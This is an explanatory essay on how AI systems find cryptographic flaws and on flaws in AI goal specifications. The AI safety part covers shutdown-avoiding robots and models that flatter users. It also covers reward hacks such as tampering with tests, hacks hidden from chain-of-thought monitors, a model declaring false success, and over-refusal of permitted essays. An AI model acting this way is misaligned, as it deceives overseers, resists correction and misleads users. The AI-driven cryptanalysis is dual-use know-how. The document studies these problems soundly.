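HAWK's designers published the signature scheme in 2022 and entered it in NIST's second signature contest. NIST moved it into the third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). By June, Anthropic had sent the designers an attack on the scheme.

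The secret key in HAWK is a set of vectors, each with many whole-number coordinates. The public key gives their lengths and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves. Anyone who finds whole-number vectors with those lengths and angles can forge the owner's signature.

Part of the route was already public. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knows one extra symmetry of the underlying grid of points can shrink the problem to at most half its size. They had no way to find such a symmetry and concluded that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

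Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, found a way to get the kind of symmetry an attacker needs. HAWK's coordinates are built from powers of a single number, ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ everywhere turns the secret key into a slightly different key, and comparing the two gives the symmetry. An attacker can't make that comparison directly without the secret, but its result is also one of the shortest vectors in a second, smaller grid that anyone can compute from the public key. The attacker finds the short vectors in that grid and works back to the secret.

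Straznickas and Weis write in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that every earlier attack of this type they knew of had used a different replacement, complex conjugation, which swaps ζ for 1/ζ. That replacement gives the second grid 1.5 times as many dimensions, which removes much of the advantage. Critics had therefore been studying the right type of attack, but with the less useful of two similar replacements.

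| Version of HAWK | Purpose | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for HAWK-256 come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and use a different measure from the other two rows. Straznickas and Weis recovered HAWK-256 keys in a few hours on one server. Breaking HAWK-512 would take 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which nobody can carry out, but that is far below the 2¹⁴³ that NIST estimates for AES-128, so HAWK-512 no longer met the contest's standard.

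The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

Anthropic's comparison of the 60 hours with two years of expert review somewhat overstates the model's advantage. Van Gent and Pulles published their step in May 2025, so human critics had about a year to combine it with the rest, and nobody has counted the hours those critics spent on HAWK. Even so, specialists had not found the missing piece, and a non-specialist obtained it for the price of a junior salary.

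Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells post-quantum security services, followed NIST's mailing list and reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers had already had weeks to check the attack in private, and they withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. Larger keys would have restored HAWK's security, but small keys were much of its appeal.

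Another researcher on the list described a weaker attack on HAWK, dated 17 July, that used a different mathematical approach and was produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This second attack makes it harder to dismiss the first as one company's luck.

### Old contest entries and a false lemma

Fluri and colleagues tested more systematically how often such searches succeed, which two successes can't show. They used CryptanalysisBench, which contains 191 designs, most of them from NIST contests. For 49 of these, researchers had already published an attack that an ordinary computer can run. Five AI models had two hours and two attempts at each design. The weakest model broke 32 of the 49 (65%) and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 (86%).

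Many of those attacks were probably in the models' training data. While working on one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that "it was broken, known attacks exist" and that it had to work from first principles. As a check, Fluri and colleagues used an attack on the signature scheme AIMer that appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. That attack, which people found, can recover a secret from 11 related outputs. None of the models rediscovered it, but some found a simpler attack that needed at least about 24 outputs.

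The other 142 designs are a better test of original work, because almost none had a published practical attack. The models broke 14 of them at full strength. Ten of these had programming errors in the sample code, and two had specifications vague enough to permit an insecure program. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself.

SpoC encrypts data on small devices and was an entry in a contest that began in 2019. One version skips a scrambling step when the message is empty. The AI models Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked out that this lets an attacker recover the whole key with two requests to the device.

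KINDI, from the 2017 contest, lets two computers agree on a key. An attacker can try to learn the recipient's secret by sending slightly altered messages and watching how the recipient reacts. Designers usually prevent this by having the recipient re-encrypt the decrypted contents and compare the result with the message received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a lemma that no two encrypted messages could lead to the same key. The lemma is false because small alterations can leave the key unchanged. Mythos 5 used the recipient's reactions to such alterations to recover the secret.

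The lemma had stood for more than eight years. Like the false lemma behind the 2014 Zcash system, it justified a faster design. Both proofs stated a reason for dropping a safeguard, and that reason would have been a good place for a critic to start.

### Asking for a review that criticises itself

The fatal error in a 2025 preprint on succinct proofs was found much sooner. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to have built proofs for a huge class of statements that were very short and very quick to check, relying only on a standard assumption about lattices called learning with errors. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) calls such a construction the field's "holy grail". Google researchers gave the preprint to a version of their Gemini model.

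A plain request to check the proof tends to produce compliments and a list of typos, according to DEV Community's *When a Model Finds a Bug in Cryptography*. The researchers therefore split the work into five steps:

1. The model writes a review.
2. It criticises its own findings and looks for any it has made up.
3. It revises the arguments.
4. It criticises the revised version.
5. It writes the final review.

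The model found that a construction did not satisfy the definition it was meant to satisfy. The construction uses a random number to compress long proofs into short summaries. The definition required that whenever two proofs agree on a certain part, their summaries of that part match for *every* random number. The construction ensured this only for almost every one. A bad number would rarely come up by chance, but an attacker can search for one, and the security proof assumed none existed.

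Two outside experts, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed the error, and Guan and Yogev added a notice to the preprint that the main theorem's proof has a gap. The preprint appeared in autumn 2025 and Google's account in February 2026, so the error went undetected for a few months at most.

Self-criticism seems a sensible remedy for a reviewer that would otherwise invent problems or praise everything. It is hard to say how much it helped, because Google's staff were writing about Google's own model, in a version the public couldn't use. DEV Community also points out that nobody outside Google knows how many reviews failed for each one that worked.

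### Checking takes longer than finding

Mythos Preview's other main result of July 2026 concerns the AES cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. The result covers seven rounds and does not affect the full cipher, so it is not a serious flaw in AES. It is relevant here because of how much work it took to check.

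The best earlier attack, from 2013, uses a huge precomputed table that describes the middle rounds. The attacker guesses some bytes of the key, calculates what the middle of the cipher should look like, and searches the table for a match. For one of those bytes, the old attack tries all 256 possible values. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whatever that byte is, so one search replaces 256. Calculating the fingerprint in the obvious way takes as much computation as it saves, but further shortcuts make the attack 200 to 800 times faster than before.

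The attack is still impractical, so nobody can test it by running it. It needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under one key, and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that sending them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but they used their knowledge of each key to supply the one table entry and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. They also had a machine-checked proof that two unrelated sets of random data almost never share a fingerprint. The proof covers the complete fingerprint, but the attack uses a shortened one, so they measured how often the shortened version matches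 by accident.

| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the attack | About 60 hours, including its own checks | About a week |
| Can anyone run it? | Yes, on HAWK-256 | No |
| Gaining confidence in it | A few hours to recover a key | Nearly a month for two researchers |

The month includes the time Nasr and Carlini spent learning the subject and writing the paper, so specialists would probably have been quicker. But specialists are scarce, and AI models can produce claims faster than specialists can read them. Nasr and Carlini think they could have finished in a tenth of the time if a machine could check an attack without running it.

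False claims take up the same people's time, and AI is not the only source of them. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports that two experts had found fatal flaws in the claimed attack by 25 May 2026. Part of the attack analysed a quantity that does not depend on the secret key, so it could reveal nothing about the key. A month later, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described an attack that they thought was fast and that relied on four unproved assumptions. Within five days they acknowledged that a counting mistake had made it look much faster than it was. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, helped expose both errors. Between May and July 2026, anyone following HAWK had to assess at least four announced attacks, two of which did not work as claimed.

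When a claimed attack can be run, a program can check whether it works. The weakest model that Fluri and colleagues tried, Claude Haiku 4.5, often submitted a key made entirely of zeros and declared success. Nobody had to check these claims by hand, because the benchmark reruns every attack against fresh secrets. When the task is only to tell two cases apart, the benchmark requires at least 17 correct answers out of 20, which guessing achieves about once in 800 attempts. Participants on NIST's mailing list asked for something similar: either a machine-checkable proof or a working attack on a smaller version before they have to study an AI-generated claim. The HAWK result would have passed such a rule immediately, but the report of an error in the succinct-proof preprint might have been rejected, because there is no key to recover.

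### Attackers with the same tools

An attacker doesn't face this bottleneck. A thief with a working exploit for Orchard would not have needed to publish it or have experts confirm it, and could have tried each lead and dropped the false ones. Better AI reviewers therefore help both attackers and defenders learn of flaws privately sooner, but they shorten the time to public demonstration only if defenders search as hard as thieves do.

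Companies try to stop attackers from using their strongest models, with mixed results. Safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked Fluri and colleagues from testing them at all, yet someone used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, the model that broke 65% of the known-broken designs, for free. Such restrictions probably slow down casual attackers, but they also slow down honest reviewers who have no special arrangement with the company.

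Defenders can start looking for flaws before attackers do. The attack on HAWK came before the scheme was in use, so its designers lost a candidate but no users were harmed. Orchard had been handling real money for four years when its flaw was found. Its operators could at least replace the circuit within days, while a flaw in a cipher built into hardware could take years to remove after it became public.

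### Flaws that AI reviewers miss

| Design | Published | Flaw or error made public | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KINDI | 2017 | 2026 | More than 8 years |
| SpoC | About 2019 | 2026 | About 7 years |
| Orchard | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years |
| HAWK | 2022 | 2026 | About 4 years |
| Succinct-proof preprint | Autumn 2025 | By February 2026 | A few months |

These latencies are long mainly because four of the designs are older than the models that found the flaws. AI reviewers are working through a backlog of old designs, and until they clear it, the flaws they find will be old on average. The preprint is the only design that a capable model could have reviewed almost from the start. It suggests that latency for new designs could fall to months, but this is weak evidence because it is a single success that its finders chose to publish.

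The bigger gap is the number of flaws that AI reviewers miss. Suppose 30% of new designs have a serious flaw, and a model reviews one design and finds nothing. The chance that this design has a serious flaw drops to about 6% if the model catches 86% of flaws, but only to 23% if it catches 30%. The 86% figure comes from flaws that people had already found and written about, and the rate for unknown flaws could be far lower.

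Mythos 5 did better with sixteen hours per design than with two, breaking 47 of the 49 known-broken schemes, including SIKE after about nine hours. In most of the new successes, it had already spotted the weakness in the shorter run but needed more time to write and run the attack. But on the weakened versions of the other designs, it failed at 12 tasks it had previously solved. Fluri and colleagues attribute these failures to chance, so a single review that finds no flaws is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

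Adding more models helps less than one might hope, because a flaw that one model misses is more likely than average to be missed by the others. All five models broke the same 24 of the 49 schemes, and all five failed on the same three. If they had succeeded or failed independently, each at its own rate, all five would have broken only about 11 schemes, and almost certainly at least one model would have broken each scheme. Some schemes are harder than others, but the models also learned from much the same literature.

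Human reviewers can also share a blind spot, as they did with HAWK, and they sometimes make the same discovery as a model. The day after Anthropic's announcement, a cryptography archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which improves the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same part of AES. So at least one of the celebrated AI discoveries might have come only slightly later without AI.

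To measure the effect properly, someone would have to treat AI review as Bernstein treated NIST's contest. They would list the designs beforehand, spend the same amount on each, publish the searches that found nothing, and then wait to see which designs people broke later. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had begun to audit other schemes. It described several further successes and some small improvements, but did not say how many searches had failed.

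## Flaws in AI goal specifications, and which practices carry over

Researchers and users have found flaws in the reward functions used to train AI systems, in written principles for those systems, and in formal designs. The formal designs are the most like protocols and auctions, because they consist of exact rules and a theorem about what those rules achieve.

### A robot that lets people switch it off

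A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount, U, to a human. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, and the robot doesn't. The robot tries to get the best result for the human and has three options:

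- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The general proof uses the same reasoning. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

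The result depends on the human choosing well. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. In that case, a robot that is 99% sure should ignore a human who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this limit, noting that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

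### Carey's sign error

Ten months after the game appeared, Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what happens if the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL is the wider theory behind the game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching and listening to them.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ represents the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human's instructions let the robot work out θ. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

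| θ | Robot's code | Probability | Robot's estimate of the risky action | Robot's choice | Real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Correct | 45% | 2 | Risky | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | −50 | Safe | 1 |
| 0 | Faulty | 5% | 2 | Risky | 2 |
| 1 | Faulty | 5% | 54 | Risky | −50 |

The average is about −1, so people would do better without the robot. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. If the human orders a shutdown partway through the risky action, the faulty robot treats the order as evidence that θ is 1 and calculates that continuing is worth 54.

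Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it does anything else. This raises the average to 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where the order takes effect if it can find a route around it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even the slightest advantage.

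The 2016 theorem remains correct, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are sound. Needham offered the same kind of defence for his protocol, but it is weaker here because people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, and an error in the goal is one of the most likely failures. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether the robot's disobedience is a bug or a feature, and the toddler example shows why some would call it a feature.

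### What the human cannot see

The game also assumes that the human sees everything relevant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed uncertainty about the robot's plans as a question for future work. *Human Control* (2023) proved that a CIRL system shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the system knows what the human has observed. Eight years after the original game, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that a robot can have a reason to disable its switch if the human and the robot each see only part of the situation.

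An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI system proposes to delete some old files. Only the system has information about whether a backup exists, and only the owner knows whether she still needs the files. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Owner needs the files | Owner doesn't need them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup exists | 1 | 3 |
| No backup | −6 | 3 |

If the system always asks, the owner refuses whenever she needs the files, because deleting them would leave her 2.5 worse off on average, and the result is worth 1.5 on average. If the system deletes without asking when there is a backup, and asks only when there isn't, the result is worth 1.75. A system designed only to serve the owner's interests therefore bypasses her half the time. It could avoid this by telling her about the backup, but in this game it can only announce the action it proposes.

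The shutdown problem remains open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for a solution: people can safely turn the system off, the system neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and it works effectively the rest of the time. Each of Carey's failed repairs violated at least one of these requirements.

### Debate and the argument nobody can check

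Some tasks are too complicated for people to judge directly. For these tasks, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

The hope is that a critic can lead the judge to the one small point where a long argument fails. For example, if a debater defends a large program, the critic picks a function, then a line in it, then the library that line calls. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed.

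Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by reading a proof, but a debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle those in PSPACE, which experts believe is much larger. In a small experiment, two programs competed to convince a weak classifier by showing it a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

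The words "perfect players" concealed a problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater can't tell which is false. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, and Bob knows from a quick test that it isn't. The test doesn't reveal the number's factors. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice divides all the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.
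2. At least one of these subclaims must be false, and Bob knows it.
3. The rules require Bob to choose one subclaim to challenge.
4. To choose correctly he would have to find a factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe.
5. He guesses, almost certainly picks a true subclaim, and loses.

A perfect player could find the factor, so the theorem is still correct. But no real system can do unlimited calculation, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that this obfuscation arose naturally in experiments. The latency was about two years.

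Geoffrey Irving, who had helped propose debate, also worked on the repairs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of calculation, even if the dishonest one does vastly more. But debaters must write out their whole argument in a form people can judge. For example, a programmer would have to document every part of the software in advance, instead of only the part a critic questions.

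The 2025 protocol brings back the step-by-step search but changes what Bob does. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she says is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

In the example, Bob can say that each of Alice's million subclaims has a 99.9999% chance of being true, which implies that about one is false. Alice can't show that any single probability is clearly wrong, so she loses even though Bob never finds the factor.

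This protection would also make Alice lose with the same argument if the number really were prime, because changing each probability by one in a million would change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable. Their protocol rejects unstable arguments whether their conclusions are true or false, so Alice must find a stable one to win. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find in a reasonable time.

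The first version of the 2025 preprint also had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the chance that a subclaim is true given other subclaims, when it should have used the chance that the subclaim is true on its own. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as co-authors. Work on the limits of debate continues, for example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

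| Design | Published | Flaw or error | Shown | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-switch game | November 2016 | The robot's model of human wishes is wrong | September 2017 | 10 months |
| Off-switch game | November 2016 | The human sees only part of the situation | November 2024 | 8 years |
| Debate | May 2018 | The honest side can't find the false subclaim | 2020 | About 2 years |
| Prover-estimator debate | June 2025 | Stability is wrongly defined in the proof | By July 2026 | At most 13 months |

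Researchers found all four flaws by reading and extending each other's work, since nobody was relying on these designs. Three of the four delays were short compared with those for authentication protocols. The field is small, though, and a table like this would omit designs that nobody examined.

### The update that rewarded flattery

The goals of deployed AI systems have a different history. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported outright delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

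OpenAI therefore recognised the flaw after about three days, and the faulty version was in public use for about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early account of the cause. After its initial training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

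Adding a new signal can reverse a preference. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. Neither signal is faulty in itself, just as the two proofs about the Wi-Fi standard were each correct.

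OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and in a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding flattery. That goal was public and plainly worded. The fault was in the reward signals, which favoured something else, so a critic who had read only the Model Spec would have found nothing wrong.

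### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour, including reward hacks. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model may tamper with the tests in a programming exercise instead of making the program work.

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for showing such shortcuts. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) announced the safety work on the new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it.

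To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

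Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the first measure tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Google found this by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. These figures measure progress through a training run, so they don't give a latency in days or months.

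Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. A separate error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6, in fewer than one episode in 10,000.

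Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, thinks that checking 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so 100 independent samples would have missed it only about one time in 4,000. The same check would catch an error in one episode out of 10,000 only about 1% of the time. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. The test resembles the recalculations that exposed negative voting weight in Germany.

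The harm from Anthropic's error is uncertain. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than they might, but he does not think these accidents are the main reason.

### Testing the written principles

Written principles can contradict one another even if training follows them perfectly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts automatically.

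Zhang and colleagues started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. For each request, the models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

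Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it opposed or favoured each value. A scenario counted as a disagreement if the scores varied widely. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

Disagreement between different companies' models doesn't prove that a specification is faulty, since the companies may want different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models with the same published Model Spec and asked three AI judges whether each answer complied with it. The most informative cases are those in which all five models failed to comply, according to a majority of the judges.

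| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models failed |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 5.1% |

The rate was 0.7% where OpenAI's models disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, when a request could serve honest research or cause harm, refusing it violated the instruction to assume that users have good intentions, and answering it violated the safety rules.

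Other failures are harder to interpret. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present any point of view and includes a similar example about a tobacco company. The refusals could come from a contradiction in the text, or from training that made the models more cautious than the text. Counting how often all five models fail doesn't show which.

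The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers, and the other two judges with about 36%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One dispute concerned a home-schooling parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, and another failed it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. By contrast, officials applying the German electoral law would all get the same number of seats for the CDU, even if they disagreed about whether the law was fair.

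### How AI goals differ from protocols and voting rules

| | Protocol | Voting rule | Goal of a trained AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the text fixes | Every message | Every step of the count | Aims, mostly in ordinary words |
| What carries it out | Software written to follow it | Officials | A model that training has only partly shaped to fit it |
| Who or what finds the gaps | Attackers and researchers | Mostly researchers | Training itself, users and researchers |
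| How people can test it before use | Search a model of the protocol | Recount altered ballots | Run millions of conversations |
| Time to withdraw it | Days to many years | Usually years | About a day for GPT-4o |

The second row is the hardest to deal with. A computer runs a protocol as written, even a flawed one, but a trained AI may not learn the goal its designers intended, because training rewards behaviour and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and it scored perfectly until somebody moved the coin.

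Training also works as a search for gaps in the specification, because it strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that no designer thought of. OpenAI reports that during one training run a model found two reward hacks that worked in nearly all its exercises, until staff noticed them. According to *CoT Monitoring*, also from OpenAI, the hacks became more complex and harder to detect as training increased. Voting rules face no comparable search, because voters don't try thousands of rankings until one breaks the count.

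That search also has the advantage of exposing gaps early. A hack that appears in a training exercise is a ready-made counterexample, provided someone is looking. Large-scale use exposes flaws as well. Flattery was visible in ordinary conversations and became public in days, while non-monotonicity needed unusual vote counts and took a century to find. But as with the older designs, how quickly a flaw is found depends on how visible it is, and the exposed reasoning in Anthropic's training went unnoticed across several models.

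### Which practices carry over

Stating assumptions and properties carries over well to formal designs. An engineer can check the four conditions in *Human Control* before relying on the off-switch argument. The practice carries over only partly to written principles, because "helpful" has no agreed formal definition and the disputes among the three AI judges show that even "accurate" is open to interpretation. Developers can still define narrower properties, such as "the reward does not change when only the reasoning changes" or "the model's opinion of a business plan does not depend on who wrote it". These don't fully define helpfulness, but a program can test them. OpenAI had stated a property but not tested it, and later concluded that its goals "need to be backed by strong evals".

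A machine search of small cases would have found the flaw in Carey's example, which has only four combinations of preference and code. A program could try every small game of this type with every simple error in the reward, much as a model checker tries every run of a protocol. A trained model can only be tested on a sample of cases. The 3,307 values in the stress test form about 5.5 million pairs, and Zhang and colleagues sampled fewer than 3% of them, with a few requests for each. Nobody has a proof like Lowe's that would extend the results to the untested cases.

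Large samples can also miss rare failures. If a million test conversations show no failure, the true rate could still be about three in a million. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce about 1,500 failures a week.

A period before release when people are paid to try to break the design also carries over, with changes. The attack on HAWK arrived before anyone depended on the scheme, so its designers could withdraw it. AI companies already pay people to attack their models, but OpenAI's safety tests in 2025 concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Flattery doesn't involve an attacker, and the people it affects may enjoy it, which is why the user trial counted in its favour. Reviewers therefore need to be rewarded for finding behaviour that users like but shouldn't get.

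Testers also need the power to delay a release. Those who thought GPT-4o felt wrong had no clear failing case to point to, and the numbers were favourable. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements block a launch and to add an optional early trial for interested users. A long contest like NIST's is impractical, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. A workable compromise would be a short period of attacks on each update and a longer one on the parts that stay the same, such as the Model Spec and the code that computes rewards.

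Logs matter more for AI systems than for protocols, because an observer can predict so little of what a model will do from the text of its goal. The model's written reasoning is a useful log, but Google's experience shows that a developer can easily spoil it. Once the reward depends on the log's contents, training improves the log instead of the behaviour. Developers should therefore not penalise the model for what it writes in its reasoning, and should regularly compare that reasoning with what the model did. They also need records of the training, including samples of exactly what the reward function received.

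AI companies have their clearest advantage in withdrawing a faulty goal. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and controlled the computers that ran it, so it didn't have to persuade a parliament or replace any hardware. This works only for models that a company runs itself, since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Withdrawal may also be incomplete. Redwood Research warns that if developers use one model's reasoning to start training the next, the new model could pick up the old one's tendency to leave things out. Carey's analysis suggests that the means of withdrawal should not depend on the goal being withdrawn.

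### Whether to ask for a proof

Some researchers think that testing will never be enough for very capable systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, propose an alternative in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof covers every case in the model, including those that no tester would think of and those that a system might deliberately avoid while under test.

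Critics answer that this moves the difficulty into the specification and the model of the world. The off-switch game illustrates their point, because its theorem was correct but Carey showed that one wrong sign in the robot's goal could make the theorem irrelevant. Carey wrote that such theorems were no substitute for a working shutdown button unless designers could meet conditions requiring "extreme precision and foresight". Experience with formal verification of protocols also supports the critics, since most of the remaining errors were in the model and the list of properties. Those models described only a few messages between computers, whereas a model of the world would have to include people.

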